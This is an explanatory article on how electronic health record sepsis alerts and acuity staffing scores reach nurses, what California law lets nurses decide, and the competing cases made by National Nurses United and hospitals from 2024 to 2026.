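# Nurses' authority over algorithmic alerts and staffing-acuity scores

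## How alerts and acuity scores reach the nurse

Hospital staff record patients' care in software called an electronic health record (EHR). In many US hospitals, the EHR also uses those records to estimate the chance that a patient will soon deteriorate, and it shows an alert on a clinician's screen when that chance passes a set level. It calculates an acuity score too, an estimate of how much nursing each patient needs, which managers use to decide how many nurses a unit gets.

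Nurses have to answer the alerts and work with the staffing, and unions and hospitals now dispute whether this takes decisions away from nurses. In April 2024, hundreds of nurses rallied outside a San Francisco conference of Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, according to *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the magazine of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest US union of registered nurses. The union argues that the software displaces nursing judgment, while hospitals answer that the software advises and the nurse decides. Both descriptions can be true of the same hospital, because several steps lie between the software's calculation and the patient's care, and the hospital settles many of them by policy.

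These tools existed before people called them AI. The section of the California Code of Regulations on the *Patient Classification System* (1996) defined a method that predicts each patient's nursing needs and turns them into staff per shift. Maranda Bradshaw, an emergency nurse manager at UC San Diego Health, told UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, that she remembers nurses drawing up decision trees for sepsis on paper. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is the condition behind the most disputed alerts. Cathy Kennedy, a president of NNU, told Mills Rodrigo (2026), for *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, that the union first became suspicious in the early 2000s. Kaiser brought in its EHR with Epic Systems in 2004, when nobody was marketing it as AI.

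By Hwang's account, Epic is still one of the two dominant suppliers, along with Oracle, which owns the former Cerner. Epic offers a sepsis model and an acuity scoring system with its electronic health record (EHR). Oracle's Clairvia calculates workload and compares it with the staff schedule. Some hospitals build their own models and connect them to their existing EHR.

### From the chart to the alert

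Much of the data the software uses comes from charting, a nurse's entry of observations and care into the EHR, so it depends on what nurses have time to enter. *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* found averages of 631 to 875 manual entries per 12-hour shift, or about one a minute. Readings sent automatically by devices made up only 5 to 20 percent of the total.

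*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that went live in the emergency departments of UC San Diego Health in December 2022. Every hour, the system pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the electronic health record and calculates the risk that sepsis will set in within the next four hours. If a patient's data differ too much from the cases in its training, it marks the patient as indeterminate, a feature its developers added to reduce false alarms. The system then writes the risk score and the main reasons for it back into the record.

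People choose the threshold, the score at which an alert fires, and the software applies it to every patient. The San Diego team set it to catch 80 percent of sepsis cases, and in earlier work about one in five alerts at that setting had been correct. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alerts but more missed patients, and hospitals cannot calculate which of those they should prefer. A later version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, fires at 0.75 and sends scores between 0.50 and 0.75 to a language model for a second check. Other hospitals use the threshold their supplier recommends. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two county emergency departments that ran Epic's model at Epic's recommended threshold of 6.

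Alerts went to physicians in the county departments, but in San Diego they go to nurses, on the reasoning that nurses open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once. The alert appears when the nurse opens the patient's chart, and it offers three replies: no infection suspected, treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the physician immediately. Nurses who choose the last can message the physician from the same window. "No infection suspected" silences the alert for 8 hours, and either of the other replies silences it for 12. Nurses can also leave the chart without replying, which they did for 5.9 percent of alerts. Each nurse received few alerts, about 1.65 per month, and more than half ended with the nurse saying they would notify the physician.

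Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor sends its alerts to remote nurses rather than directly to the ward. Kaiser Permanente (2024) says its researchers developed the system using data from more than 1.5 million patients. According to Medical Xpress (2020), it scans records hourly in 21 Northern California hospitals for patients at significant risk of decline over the next 12 hours. A regional team of specially trained nurses receives each alert, reads the chart and judges whether anyone needs to see the patient. If so, they contact the hospital's rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a patient outside intensive care deteriorates. That team examines the patient and works out the next step with the physician. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, adds that the remote nurses follow their own response protocol.

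*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*, an account from Kaiser's research division, reports that Kaiser removed the score from frontline clinicians' screens when it extended its alert program beyond the two pilot hospitals. A ward nurse at Kaiser therefore mostly learns of an alert when a colleague comes to check on a patient. The hospital then decides how much discretion to leave to bedside nurses. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American, for *AI enters the exam room*, that bedside staff there must evaluate every alert the central team sends.

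Hospitals turn alerts into work through protocols, written sequences of steps that staff must follow once a stated condition arises. A hospital can write much of this itself, as Ochsner Health, a system centered on Louisiana, did for sepsis. Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues (2023) report in *Alert to Action* that Ochsner took Epic's sepsis model, which sorts patients into four categories of risk, and chose to interrupt staff only for the top two. Ochsner's staff then designed a screen that asks the nurse whether the symptoms suggest infection, whether at least two listed signs are present, such as fever or a fast heart rate, and whether there is organ dysfunction that a chronic condition does not explain. Answering no to any question silences the alert for 24 hours. If all three answers are yes, a prompt appears to start the nursing sepsis protocol, which lets the nurse order a lactate test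 (a blood test that helps show how ill a septic patient is), check vital signs more often and start a timer that the whole team can see.

Over six months in 2022, staff answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients and started treatment under the protocol for 39 of them. For 182 of the others, they recorded that the patient was already receiving appropriate care. A physician can close the alert by choosing "I do not believe the patient clinically has sepsis." A nurse who has answered yes to all three questions doesn't have that option, but can choose "other" and enter a required comment.

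The tasks that follow an alert are physical and take time. San Diego measured its staff against a sepsis bundle, a standard package of early treatment: blood cultures before antibiotics, antibiotics within three hours, lactate tests, and 30 milliliters of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about two liters for a 70-kilogram adult. Nurses draw the blood, hang the fluid and antibiotics, watch how the patient responds and chart all of it.

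### From the chart to the next shift's staffing

Nurses used to score patient acuity manually. PatientCareLink's *Intensive Care Unit* (2016) describes nurses at Massachusetts General Hospital classifying each patient in the QuadraMed AcuityPlus software on admission and once a day. The hospital resisted classifying patients every shift because that would leave nurses less time with them. Newer tools calculate the score from charting that nurses already do. *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool*, from UCLA Health, gives reduced documentation as one reason the health system introduced its tool in 2021.

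Acuity tools use different inputs. Sentara Health's tool, PANT, is a set of fixed rules inside the EHR that uses nursing documentation and physicians' orders to calculate how long safe care will take, according to the Academy of Medical-Surgical Nurses' *Medical-Surgical Nurses Play Important Role in New Patient Acuity Nursing Tool*. The supplier's description of Clairvia on Slashdot's software listing, *Cerner Clairvia Description*, mentions outcomes, interventions and observations. In the systems Hwang describes, the software reviews nurses' charting every four to five hours and predicts how much staff the next shift will need. The scores leave out care that nobody charted, which is the root of the unions' complaint about undercounting.

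Hospitals usually convert acuity scores into staffing numbers through nursing hours per patient day, the hours of nursing that one patient receives in 24 hours. Sentara converts its scores into that unit and compares them with its staffing grid, a table of hours that the hospital has fixed in advance, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Sentara Health team creates nursing tool to more evenly distribute workload*. In a hypothetical unit of 24 patients whose scores call for 8 hours each, the total is 192 hours a day, or eight nurses on each of two 12-hour shifts. If management's grid allows only 6 hours per patient, and the hospital staffs to the grid, the unit gets six nurses a shift. Children's Health, a pediatric system, makes a similar decision with a different measure. In its podcast *Revolutionizing Nursing Care*, nurse leader Marshall Stephenson said that the hospital determines what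 the average acuity per nurse should be on each unit.

California's rule on *Nursing Service Staff* (2003), in the California Code of Regulations, sets a maximum number of patients per licensed nurse, such as two in intensive care and, from 2005, five on medical and surgical wards. If the hypothetical unit were a medical ward, it would need at least five nurses on every shift. Hospitals must add staff above this minimum according to their patient classification systems. The California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022) likewise describes the ratios as minimums that the classification system may require hospitals to exceed.

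The 2003 text also requires the system to reflect a registered nurse's assessment, which hospitals obtain in different ways. Laguna Honda Hospital's *Acute Patient Classification System (PCS) and Staffing Requirements* (2023), a policy that the San Francisco hospital drafted for approval that year, has a registered nurse with demonstrated skill in the tool assess every patient's projected needs for each shift. At Kaiser, the Epic system scores patients from charted data, so nurses' assessments reach the score mostly through the chart. Nurses check a sample once a year, three patients per nurse per shift on ordinary wards and two in intensive care, as Kaiser Permanente describes in *Enhancing care precision with EPIC Validation leadership*.

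### What a nurse may do, and what needs an order

Each state writes its own licensing law. In California, the setting for much of the dispute, section 2725 of the Business and Professions Code lets a registered nurse observe a patient's signs and symptoms, determine whether they are abnormal, and respond by reporting, referring or starting emergency procedures. The California Board of Registered Nursing, in *An Explanation of Scope of RN Practice Including Standardized Procedures* (1995), counts care for a patient's safety, comfort and protection among the nurse's independent functions, and drawing blood as part of nursing practice. So a nurse who concludes that something is wrong with a patient can call in a physician or an emergency team without anyone's permission.

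Medication, intravenous fluids and most other treatments need an order from a physician or another authorized prescriber. Some steps are instead covered by a standardized procedure, a written policy that authorizes nurses in advance to take them when certain conditions hold. Ochsner's nurse-driven protocol works similarly, in that the nurse orders the lactate test because the hospital has already approved it. A risk score has no legal power to prescribe anything, but an alert can seem to give orders because the protocol it triggers may carry an authorization that physicians and managers approved months earlier for patients in general.

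California's rule on *Planning and Implementing Patient Care*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires a registered nurse to assess each patient directly on every shift. Under that wording, an alert can prompt an assessment but cannot replace one. The state's standards of competence, in the California Board of Registered Nursing text, also call for the nurse to act as the patient's advocate by taking action to change decisions that go against the patient's interests or wishes.

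The charge nurse, who runs a unit for a shift, decides which nurse takes which patients. Acuity scores inform both this decision and the number of nurses on the shift. A score can help a charge nurse divide six heavy patients fairly among three nurses without adding a fourth nurse. In its notice *Workload Score Column Now Available*, Houston Methodist told charge nurses that Epic's score does not replace their clinical discretion. That discretion covers assignments, while under the California rule the administrator of nursing service or a designee is responsible for the written staffing plan.

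### Four ways to say no

Reports on the dispute often use "override" for four different acts. The mildest is disagreeing with an output, as when a nurse thinks a patient is sicker than the score indicates and perhaps tells someone. UCLA Health collects such disagreements in a yearly survey that compares nurses' ratings with the tool's, and uses the mismatches to revise the tool. The survey improves later scores but doesn't help a nurse during the current shift.

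Editing a score means changing the number or category that the software has recorded, and the EHR can prevent this. In *After a pause, the workload intensity forecaster returns*, Asante told staff at its hospitals that charge nurses should use only Epic to make assignments and look up acuity. They had previously duplicated this work in a second program. Asante acknowledged that the biggest concern was "the inability to override scores," and it expected the need for overrides to fade as nurses' feedback improved the scoring. A charge nurse there could still disagree, write to the task force in charge of the tool and make assignments on other grounds, but could not change the score.

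Declining the action an alert calls for is a clinical decision that a nurse can make without touching the software. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman with very low blood pressure who arrived by ambulance and set off a sepsis flag. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, reasoned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it might end up in her lungs, and refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. Hart could object on his own authority, but the alternative treatment needed the physician's order. A nurse may also be able to stand down an alert, which means deciding that it needs no further action. San Diego's EHR allows this through the reply "no infection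 suspected", but Boussina and colleagues describe no way for the nurse to change the risk score. Asante's charge nurses could likewise set a score aside but not correct it, so the claim that "the nurse can override" may be true of disregarding a score and false of changing it, even in the same hospital.

A nurse who declines a patient assignment tells the charge nurse or manager that, given their whole load, they cannot safely take this patient, or one more patient. California law indirectly supports some of these refusals, because a hospital may not assign a nurse to a unit until it has determined that the nurse is competent to work there, and it may not exceed the legal patient-to-nurse ratio.

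On a real shift, nurses tend to dispute a score and refuse an assignment at the same time. When Keck Medicine, the University of Southern California's hospital system, adopted Clairvia, its nurses pressed management into agreeing to a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on the nursing hours a patient needs. Allysha Shin, an intensive care nurse there, told Hwang that she expects colleagues to use the memo to say "this person needs to be one-on-one and not paired." A nurse who says that is both disputing Clairvia's score and turning down a second patient. Even if the nurse's decision on hours stands, someone still has to find another nurse for the second patient.

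## The unions' case that algorithms displace nursing judgment

The Keck nurses wanted the final say on nursing hours because, their union argues, a nurse at the bedside learns things about a patient that the software never receives. NNU has built a national campaign on that claim. The union also says hospitals adopt these tools without proof that they are safe and use them to spend less on skilled nursing. It therefore argues that nurses must be free to refuse the software's recommendations, and that companies and hospitals must prove the software safe before using it on patients.

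### What the record leaves out

National Nurses United says on its campaign page, *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, that algorithms often miss signs such as the smell of a patient's breath, skin tone and demeanor. A fruity smell on the breath can mean that a diabetic patient's blood is turning acidic, but no risk score reflects such a sign unless someone charts it. At a 2024 union briefing covered in Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, nurses said that vital signs in children and older people may not show a decline until it is too late, while a nurse may already have noticed that the patient looks different.

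Elven Mitchell, the intensive care nurse at Kaiser's Modesto hospital, also serves on its rapid response team. He told Hwang that he finds the sickest patients by going around and asking nurses whether any of their patients worry them. Jeff Breslin, a nurse in Lansing, Michigan, objected to automated hand-offs, in which Epic's software summarizes the chart for the next shift and the two nurses never speak. He once nearly gave a potentially harmful dose because the medication record lacked an entry. He knew which drugs that patient's treatment normally involved, so he searched the notes and found the entry in the wrong place. His case counts against automated summaries more than against alerts, because the information was in the chart.

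The unions' case requires only that nurses sometimes know something relevant that the software doesn't. This advantage has limits, because nurses already chart hundreds of observations per shift, and alert software checks every patient hourly, which no nurse can do.

*Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Castillo, 2023) extends the argument from observation to treatment. Bonnie Castillo, NNU's executive director, submitted it to a forum on AI and work, to which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues had invited her. She argued that clinical algorithms apply what is true of a population to patients it may not fit, and that the risk is greater for racial and ethnic groups that the data cover poorly. Adam Hart's dialysis patient in Nevada, whom the protocol's standard fluids could have harmed, is the kind of case she had in mind.

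### Proof before use

Castillo told the senators that no law required external validation, a test of a model on patients other than those its developers used. Michelle Mahon, NNU's assistant director of nursing practice, told Hwang that most companies offer no proof that their products are safe or effective. The union usually compares these products to drugs, which makers must test before sale. KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has authorized some AI products, but mostly without the comprehensive data it requires for new medicines.

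The main published evidence in Castillo's statement concerns a sepsis warning system that hundreds of hospitals had adopted. She reported that it missed over 67 percent of sepsis cases when outside researchers tested it. The hospitals bought the system before the researchers tested it, which supports her complaint about the order of events. But the test also shows that researchers can evaluate such a tool, so her remark that there is "no current method for evaluating AI" goes too far. Her other example is weaker because she linked at least four deaths in the Veterans Affairs health system to errors in Cerner's electronic health records, but did not say that an alert or a score played any part.

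Castillo argued from the lack of testing to the precautionary principle, an idea from public health. She quoted A. Wallace Hayes, a Harvard professor, who holds that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. A hospital could satisfy that principle by running a new model silently for some months, comparing its scores with what happened to patients, and then switching on the alerts. Castillo went further and wanted employers to prove a tool safe, effective and equitable "under specific conditions and for the specific populations" concerned before they used it on anyone. By that standard, a good result from San Diego's emergency departments would not entitle a rural hospital in another state to install the same model. In *Humanity is the heart of nursing*, she told members more plainly to use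 the greatest precaution until science has proved something safe.

One objection to waiting for more proof is that delay can also kill patients. KQED reported Kaiser's claim that its Advance Alert Monitor saves about 500 lives a year. If that is roughly right, delaying such a tool for a year could lead to deaths it would have prevented, and a rule that counts only the harms of using it would miss them. NNU replies that hospitals have a better-tested option. It points to research suggesting that patients die less often when each nurse has fewer of them, as Mills Rodrigo reported, and it campaigns for federal limits on patients per nurse. But a hospital could hire more nurses and run the alerts too, so NNU's reply works only if employers buy software in place of nurses.

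In her statement, Castillo also said that no AI can be tuned finely enough to predict the right diagnosis and treatment for an individual patient. Taken literally, this would make the demand for proof pointless, since no tool could ever meet it. The two positions are compatible if the proof is about how a tool performs across a population and the nurse's right to refuse covers the patients whom the average doesn't fit.

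### Deskilling

Deskilling means splitting skilled work into simple steps that lower-paid, less trained staff can carry out. In Castillo's account, software first records what nurses do, and managers use the records to break nursing into discrete tasks. An algorithm then takes over the decisions that connected those tasks, and lower-paid staff follow its instructions. The registered nurses who remain take more patients and exercise less judgment. The union also argues that judgment comes from years of assessing patients. If so, the right to refuse an algorithm would lose value over time, because nurses who had done fewer assessments would have less basis for disagreeing with the software.

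The clearest example in Hwang's article is Kaiser's system for patient messages. Software sorts the messages and sends some to a physician. The rest go to a medical assistant, who decides whether a registered nurse should see them. Heather Aguirre, a charge nurse in Napa, objected that judging urgency is nurses' work and that medical assistants have no training for it. Hwang also cites the AI "nurses" that Nvidia and Hippocratic AI advertised at $9 an hour. Mills Rodrigo compares that price with about $40 an hour for a registered nurse. The difference is a clear incentive to use the software, though the advertised "nurse" only talked to a patient about medications after discharge and could not do physical tasks such as drawing blood or hanging a bag of fluid.

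Neither example involves a deterioration alert or an acuity score. For those tools, the union mostly infers employers' aims from thin staffing and layoffs. Hospitals often attribute their use of the software to a shortage of nurses, but Castillo denied that there was one. She cited a 2017 federal report that projected enough nurses in all but a handful of states, and said that 1.2 million people with active licenses were not working as registered nurses because hospitals had made the job unsafe. Her figures support better conditions as the long-term remedy, but they are less help to a manager who can't fill tonight's shift.

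### The Kaiser protest and the Bill of Rights

The California Nurses Association (CNA), the state affiliate of National Nurses United (NNU), made this argument at a rally outside Kaiser's San Francisco Medical Center at noon on Monday, April 22, 2024. Kaiser's Integrated Care Experience conference, which featured its use of analytics and AI, opened that day. CNA had promised hundreds of nurses in NNU's *California Nurses Association demand patient safeguards against artificial intelligence technology* (2024). KQED estimated the crowd at about 200, and 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals* also put it in the hundreds. KQED's estimate is small compared with the 24,000 Kaiser nurses CNA represented, but turnout is a poor measure of opinion, especially at noon on a Monday, when most people can't leave work.

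The marchers carried signs reading "Trust nurses, not AI" and asked health care companies to pause the rollout of new AI. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a CNA president, wanted Kaiser to test each tool and review it with nurses before deploying it, and wanted unions to have the power to decide whether and how employers used AI. Kaiser replied that AI does not replace human assessment. Robert Pearl, who used to run Kaiser's physician group, told KQED that he agreed with the nurses' concerns but was optimistic about what the technology could do for patients.

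That month the union also published its Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights, a statement of principles with no legal force that it meant to use when judging new laws and policies. In it, National Nurses United claimed rights to in-person care, safety, privacy, transparency, professional judgment, autonomy and collective advocacy. The right to safety restates the precautionary principle, under which products would have to be tested before they reach the market and monitored by a regulator afterwards.

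The right to professional judgment lets nurses override AI decisions "when doing so is clinically appropriate," within what their license allows and without threat of discipline or dismissal. The union did not say who decides whether an override was appropriate. The protection against discipline is weak if a manager decides afterwards, but if the decision is the nurse's alone, a hospital could hardly act on a careless override.

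The union applied the right to override to software that manages workers as well as to clinical tools, so the right covers staffing. Castillo had been more explicit in her Senate statement, which included determining nurse staffing in the right to override. A nurse who determines staffing commits the hospital to paying for another nurse, which goes beyond changing one patient's care by refusing a treatment on clinical grounds.

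She also argued that a right to override was not enough. She said software companies and hospitals use that right to hold clinicians liable for any harm, yet limit clinicians' ability to understand the tools or control their use. She asked Congress for a legal right to bargain over whether an employer adopts AI at all. She also wanted bargaining to be a condition of participation, one of the terms a hospital must meet to treat Medicare and Medicaid patients.

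Patients would also gain a veto, because under the right to autonomy a hospital would need their consent before using AI to diagnose or treat them. Whether an hourly risk score counts as diagnosis is unclear. If it does, an emergency department would have to ask every arriving patient for consent, including those too ill to answer, who are the most likely to benefit from an alert.

### From Kaiser to Palantir

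In May 2024, after surveying its members, National Nurses United (NNU) called for an immediate pause on AI in health care through its president, Deborah Burger. The pause did not come, and over the next two years nurses mostly protested AI alongside older grievances. On September 23, 2025, CNA picketed 22 Kaiser sites over layoffs, alleged wage theft and untested technology, according to NNU. Gomez (2025), in *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI*, reported dozens of nurses at the East Hollywood site.

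The New York State Nurses Association, another NNU affiliate, began the largest nurses' strike in New York City's history on January 12, 2026. About 15,000 nurses were on strike at its peak, according to Truthout's *Striking nurses from coast to coast stood up to corporate forces*. Nurses at three private hospitals settled after a month, and about 4,200 at a fourth stayed out until February 21. Health insurance and pensions were the main issues, but pickets outside NewYork-Presbyterian also carried signs such as "Pay me like one of your AI robots," which Mills Rodrigo described as new. Later that year, Montefiore Medical Center laid off 12 nurses. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4* (2026) announced rallies around the country in response and reported a union officer's claim that AI was replacing the nurses in violation of their new contract.

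By then NNU was also targeting HCA Healthcare's partnership with Palantir, a data company that also works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). HCA, a large for-profit hospital chain, schedules and staffs nurses with an app called Timpani, which the union says runs on Palantir software. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) announced a protest against the partnership for April 18. The union's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026) reports that members stopped traffic in eight cities on August 27. About 1,500 nurses marched to the ICE office in San Francisco on September 30, according to KALW's *Nurses rally in San Francisco against Palantir’s work with ICE* (2026). Palantir told the station that it never shares data between customers.

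The San Francisco march was more than seven times the size KQED had estimated for the 2024 rally, but it centered on immigration enforcement, so its size is weak evidence of how many nurses care about risk scores. The demand to drop Palantir is also different from a demand for more authority, since a hospital could switch to a similar scheduler from another company and leave its nurses with the same authority as before.

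The protest in Tampa on December 2, 2026, was closer to the original argument. Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse at an HCA hospital in Sarasota, said in WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) that Timpani had cut the number of staff at the start of a shift and created partial shifts when the unit didn't need them. The union also cited its survey of 256 Timpani users, in which nurses linked the software to understaffed shifts and the wrong mix of skills on a unit. Palantir had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said its software helps hospitals get patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths. The protest came as NNU's members began contract talks at 18 HCA facilities, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). A survey that a union runs among its own side during bargaining can show that nurses have this complaint,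 but not that the software caused the staffing problems.

Researchers outside the union have so far added testimony rather than measurements. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real accounts, who spends a week looking for someone able to override the schedule. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the accounts came from eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, all of them NNU members. Nurses described working six shifts in a row and having requests for days off ignored. HCA responded that 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable measure of the tool's effects, and Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common such experiences are.

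CNA picketed 22 Kaiser sites again on September 1, 2026, early in contract talks for more than 25,000 nurses. In National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold informational pickets at 22 California hospitals*, Deb Capistrano, a San Francisco nurse, said the union wants new technology to be tested and regulated, and nurses to be included in the conversation about using it. Kaiser said it meets or exceeds the state's staffing rules, according to KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026).

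### NNU among other unions

Mills Rodrigo describes NNU as one of the earliest and most forceful opponents of AI in the US labor movement. Many unions ask for a say in how employers introduce the technology. NNU also wants to bargain over whether they introduce it, and it wants a halt until there is proof. It doesn't reject AI outright, and its leaders say at nearly every rally that they welcome technology that adds to nurses' skills.

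Some other unions have moved toward NNU's position. About 2,400 Kaiser mental health clinicians in the National Union of Healthcare Workers struck for a day in March 2026, partly over new technology (People's World, *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care*, 2026). Members of the union UE joined the August protests against Palantir (UE, 2026). But concerns about AI do not always carry through to the settlement. Nurses at Mass General Brigham rallied outside an AI forum in September, urging investment in staff (Kuchno, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*, 2026). When nurses at its Brigham and Women's Hospital ratified a contract in November, their union, the Massachusetts Nurses Association, which is not an NNU affiliate, listed its priorities as temporary staffing, insurance, wages, education and a stable workforce (WHDH, *Nurses at Brigham and Women's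 Hospital ratify new contract*, 2026).

### If only some of the premises hold

Studies can settle whether the record lacks something a nurse can see, and whether anyone has tested a given tool. Evidence on whether employers mean to cut or deskill nursing has to come from budgets, layoffs and staffing before and after employers introduced the software. NNU tends to present these claims as one case, but its demands rest on different claims.

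Of the unions' demands, the right to override needs the least justification. Even if alerts were right more often than nurses overall, a nurse who saw a dialysis catheter would still know something decisive about that patient. But nurses do need to be able to identify the patients for whom an alert is wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis alerts are correct, about the rate in San Diego's earlier work. If nurses override 60 of the 80 false alerts and only 2 of the correct ones, they avoid a lot of unnecessary treatment but delay care for two patients with sepsis. If they override three quarters of all alerts indiscriminately, they dismiss the same number of false alerts but also miss 15 of the 20 patients with sepsis.

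The demand for proof rests on the absence of testing, whatever a hospital's reason for buying the tool. The union's general claim about testing is too broad. Boussina and colleagues, for example, published a study of how COMPOSER affected care in San Diego. A good result would weaken the case for pausing that tool, but it wouldn't answer Castillo's complaint that nothing obliged a hospital to run such a study, so her case for a rule would remain.

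An employer's bad motives would prove little about whether a score is accurate, since a hospital determined to save money can buy an excellent acuity tool and then staff its wards below the levels it recommends, while a generous hospital can buy a poor tool. The unions' premise about employers instead supports their claim that a right to override is not enough, because the employer controls discipline, workload and whether a second nurse is available. That claim doesn't require proof of bad faith. The hospital pays for nursing hours and also chooses the threshold and the staffing grid, and this ordinary conflict of interest is enough to justify bargaining over both.

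The demand for a general pause is the most open to objection. It depends on the tools being untested and on hospitals using them in place of nurses, since otherwise patients could have both. Where a hospital has tested an alert on its own patients, kept its staffing, and lets nurses override the alert without penalty, NNU's argument gives little reason to refuse it. The union also says it welcomes tools that complement bedside skills, which would seem to require accepting such an alert.

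## The hospitals' case that the tools advise and the nurse decides

Hospitals say their alert software watches every patient's record, draws attention to a few patients, and leaves the decisions to people. They add that a standard trigger protects patients when a unit is short of staff or experience, and that nurses worked under protocols long before anyone automated the trigger.

### Why hospitals want a second watcher

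Patients on general wards often get worse for hours before they collapse. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, a study of remote rapid response, reports that vital signs worsen for an average of six hours. At Kaiser's Northern California hospitals, only 3 to 4 percent of admissions involved a transfer to intensive care, but those patients accounted for as much as a quarter of hospital deaths, according to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023).

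Staff can miss those hours for ordinary reasons. If a nurse measures a patient's vital signs every four hours, a decline that begins just after one round is not recorded until the next. *Prediction of Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Adult Patients with Hematologic Malignancies*, a 2016 paper describing a model for blood cancer patients, argued that heavier workloads and more hand-offs had made declining patients harder to spot.

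The engineering answer is redundancy, which means designing a system to keep working when one part fails. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* applies the idea to hospital wards, where rescue usually depends on one person at the bedside raising the alarm. Software can help there even if it is worse than the nurse. Suppose that, of 100 declining patients, nurses notice 80 in time and the software alone would detect 50. If the software catches half of the 20 that nurses miss, the number missed falls to 10. The real gain is probably smaller, since the software reads what nurses have charted and will tend to miss some of the same patients.

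Hospitals also want care to depend less on who is on shift. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation wrote that Duke's hospital relied on "frontline staff with varying levels of knowledge and experience" to identify deteriorating patients. Two nurses who see the same readings may disagree about whether to call for help, while a fixed threshold treats patients with the same readings alike.

There is some evidence that practice varies in this way. *Physical assessment competencies for nurses* describes a large academic medical center with high turnover and many newly licensed nurses. Between 2014 and 2017, its nurses called the rapid response team more often but later. When senior staff ran simulated emergencies with the units that called most, many nurses skipped the physical assessment. The hospital retrained its nurses in that skill, so its experience supports the worry about uneven practice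 but does not show that software is the remedy. A common trigger also repeats its errors, so a threshold that is wrong for dialysis patients is wrong for them on every shift.

### Protocols came before the software

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the manual routine that Kaiser's software was meant to improve on. Staff took a patient's vital signs from the chart, gave points for abnormal values, and called a rapid response team if the total passed a threshold. The National Early Warning Score works this way. A nurse using it on paper already had to act on a number, and hospitals can fairly say that the software only adds up the points.

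Automating the call to the rapid response team didn't need machine learning either. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital where a monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs straight to the team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1 percent) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5 percent). The researchers compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the fall.

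*Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* argues that hospitals historically had the warning signs but lacked a reliable way to act on them. If so, a protocol with fixed steps helps even without better prediction, because it requires someone to respond no matter who or what noticed the problem.

The comparison with paper scoring has limits. A nurse who adds up the points can see which reading produced the total and measure it again if it looks wrong, which is harder when software combines dozens of inputs. Software also applies the rule to every patient every hour, while busy staff applied the paper version unevenly. Nurses lose some informal discretion as a result, which they may have used well or badly. Hospitals would answer that uneven application was the problem they set out to fix.

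### Medicare's sepsis measure

Hospitals have another reason to fix the steps for sepsis in advance. Since October 2015 they have reported a quality measure called SEP-1 to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans. They review the charts of a sample of adults discharged with a sepsis diagnosis and check whether staff completed a bundle of steps on time. The bundle is much the same as the one San Diego used to measure its staff. The blood tests and antibiotics are due within three hours. Only patients with very high lactate or low blood pressure need the fluid, and the sickest need further steps within six hours, such as a drug to raise blood pressure.

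A case passes only if staff completed every step that applied to that patient. If a patient needs six steps, and staff complete each one on time in 95 percent of cases, independently of the others, about 74 percent of such cases pass. A hospital that relies on nurses and physicians to remember each step will fail often, even with good staff. Medicare publishes the results, and from the 2026 fiscal year they also count toward a program that adjusts hospitals' payments.

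The clock starts when the chart shows infection, abnormal signs and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another, the same three items that nurses check on Ochsner's screen. It can also start when a clinician documents severe sepsis. The definition does not require an alert, so the clock can start whether a nurse, a physician or a program noticed the signs, or nobody did. Staff rarely know in the moment what start time a reviewer will later assign. The safe policy for the hospital is therefore to begin the blood tests at the first sign of sepsis, whether a person or a program noticed it.

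SEP-1 strengthens the hospitals' point about protocols, because a nurse who objects to drawing blood after an alert might have had to draw it after a paper checklist too. But the measure also encourages hospitals to do too much. Its sample contains only patients who ended up with a sepsis diagnosis, so needless cultures for patients without sepsis don't lower the score. A nurse who dismisses a false alert spares the patient a needle but doesn't raise the hospital's SEP-1 score, while wrongly dismissing a real one may cause the hospital to fail a case.

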